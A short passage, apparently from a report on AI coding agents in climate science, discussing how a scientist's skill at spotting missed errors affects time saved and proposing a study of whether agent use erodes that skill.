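A scientist's skill affects how much time an agent saves, because someone who has never written an area-weighted average is less likely to notice when one is missing. In the first case above, the agent no longer saves time if the share of tasks with a missed error rises from 5 to 12 percent. The interviews and surveys don't measure whether using agents makes scientists worse at noticing errors. Researchers could test this by asking two groups of doctoral students to find planted errors in climate scripts, giving only one group an agent for a year, and then retesting both groups without it.
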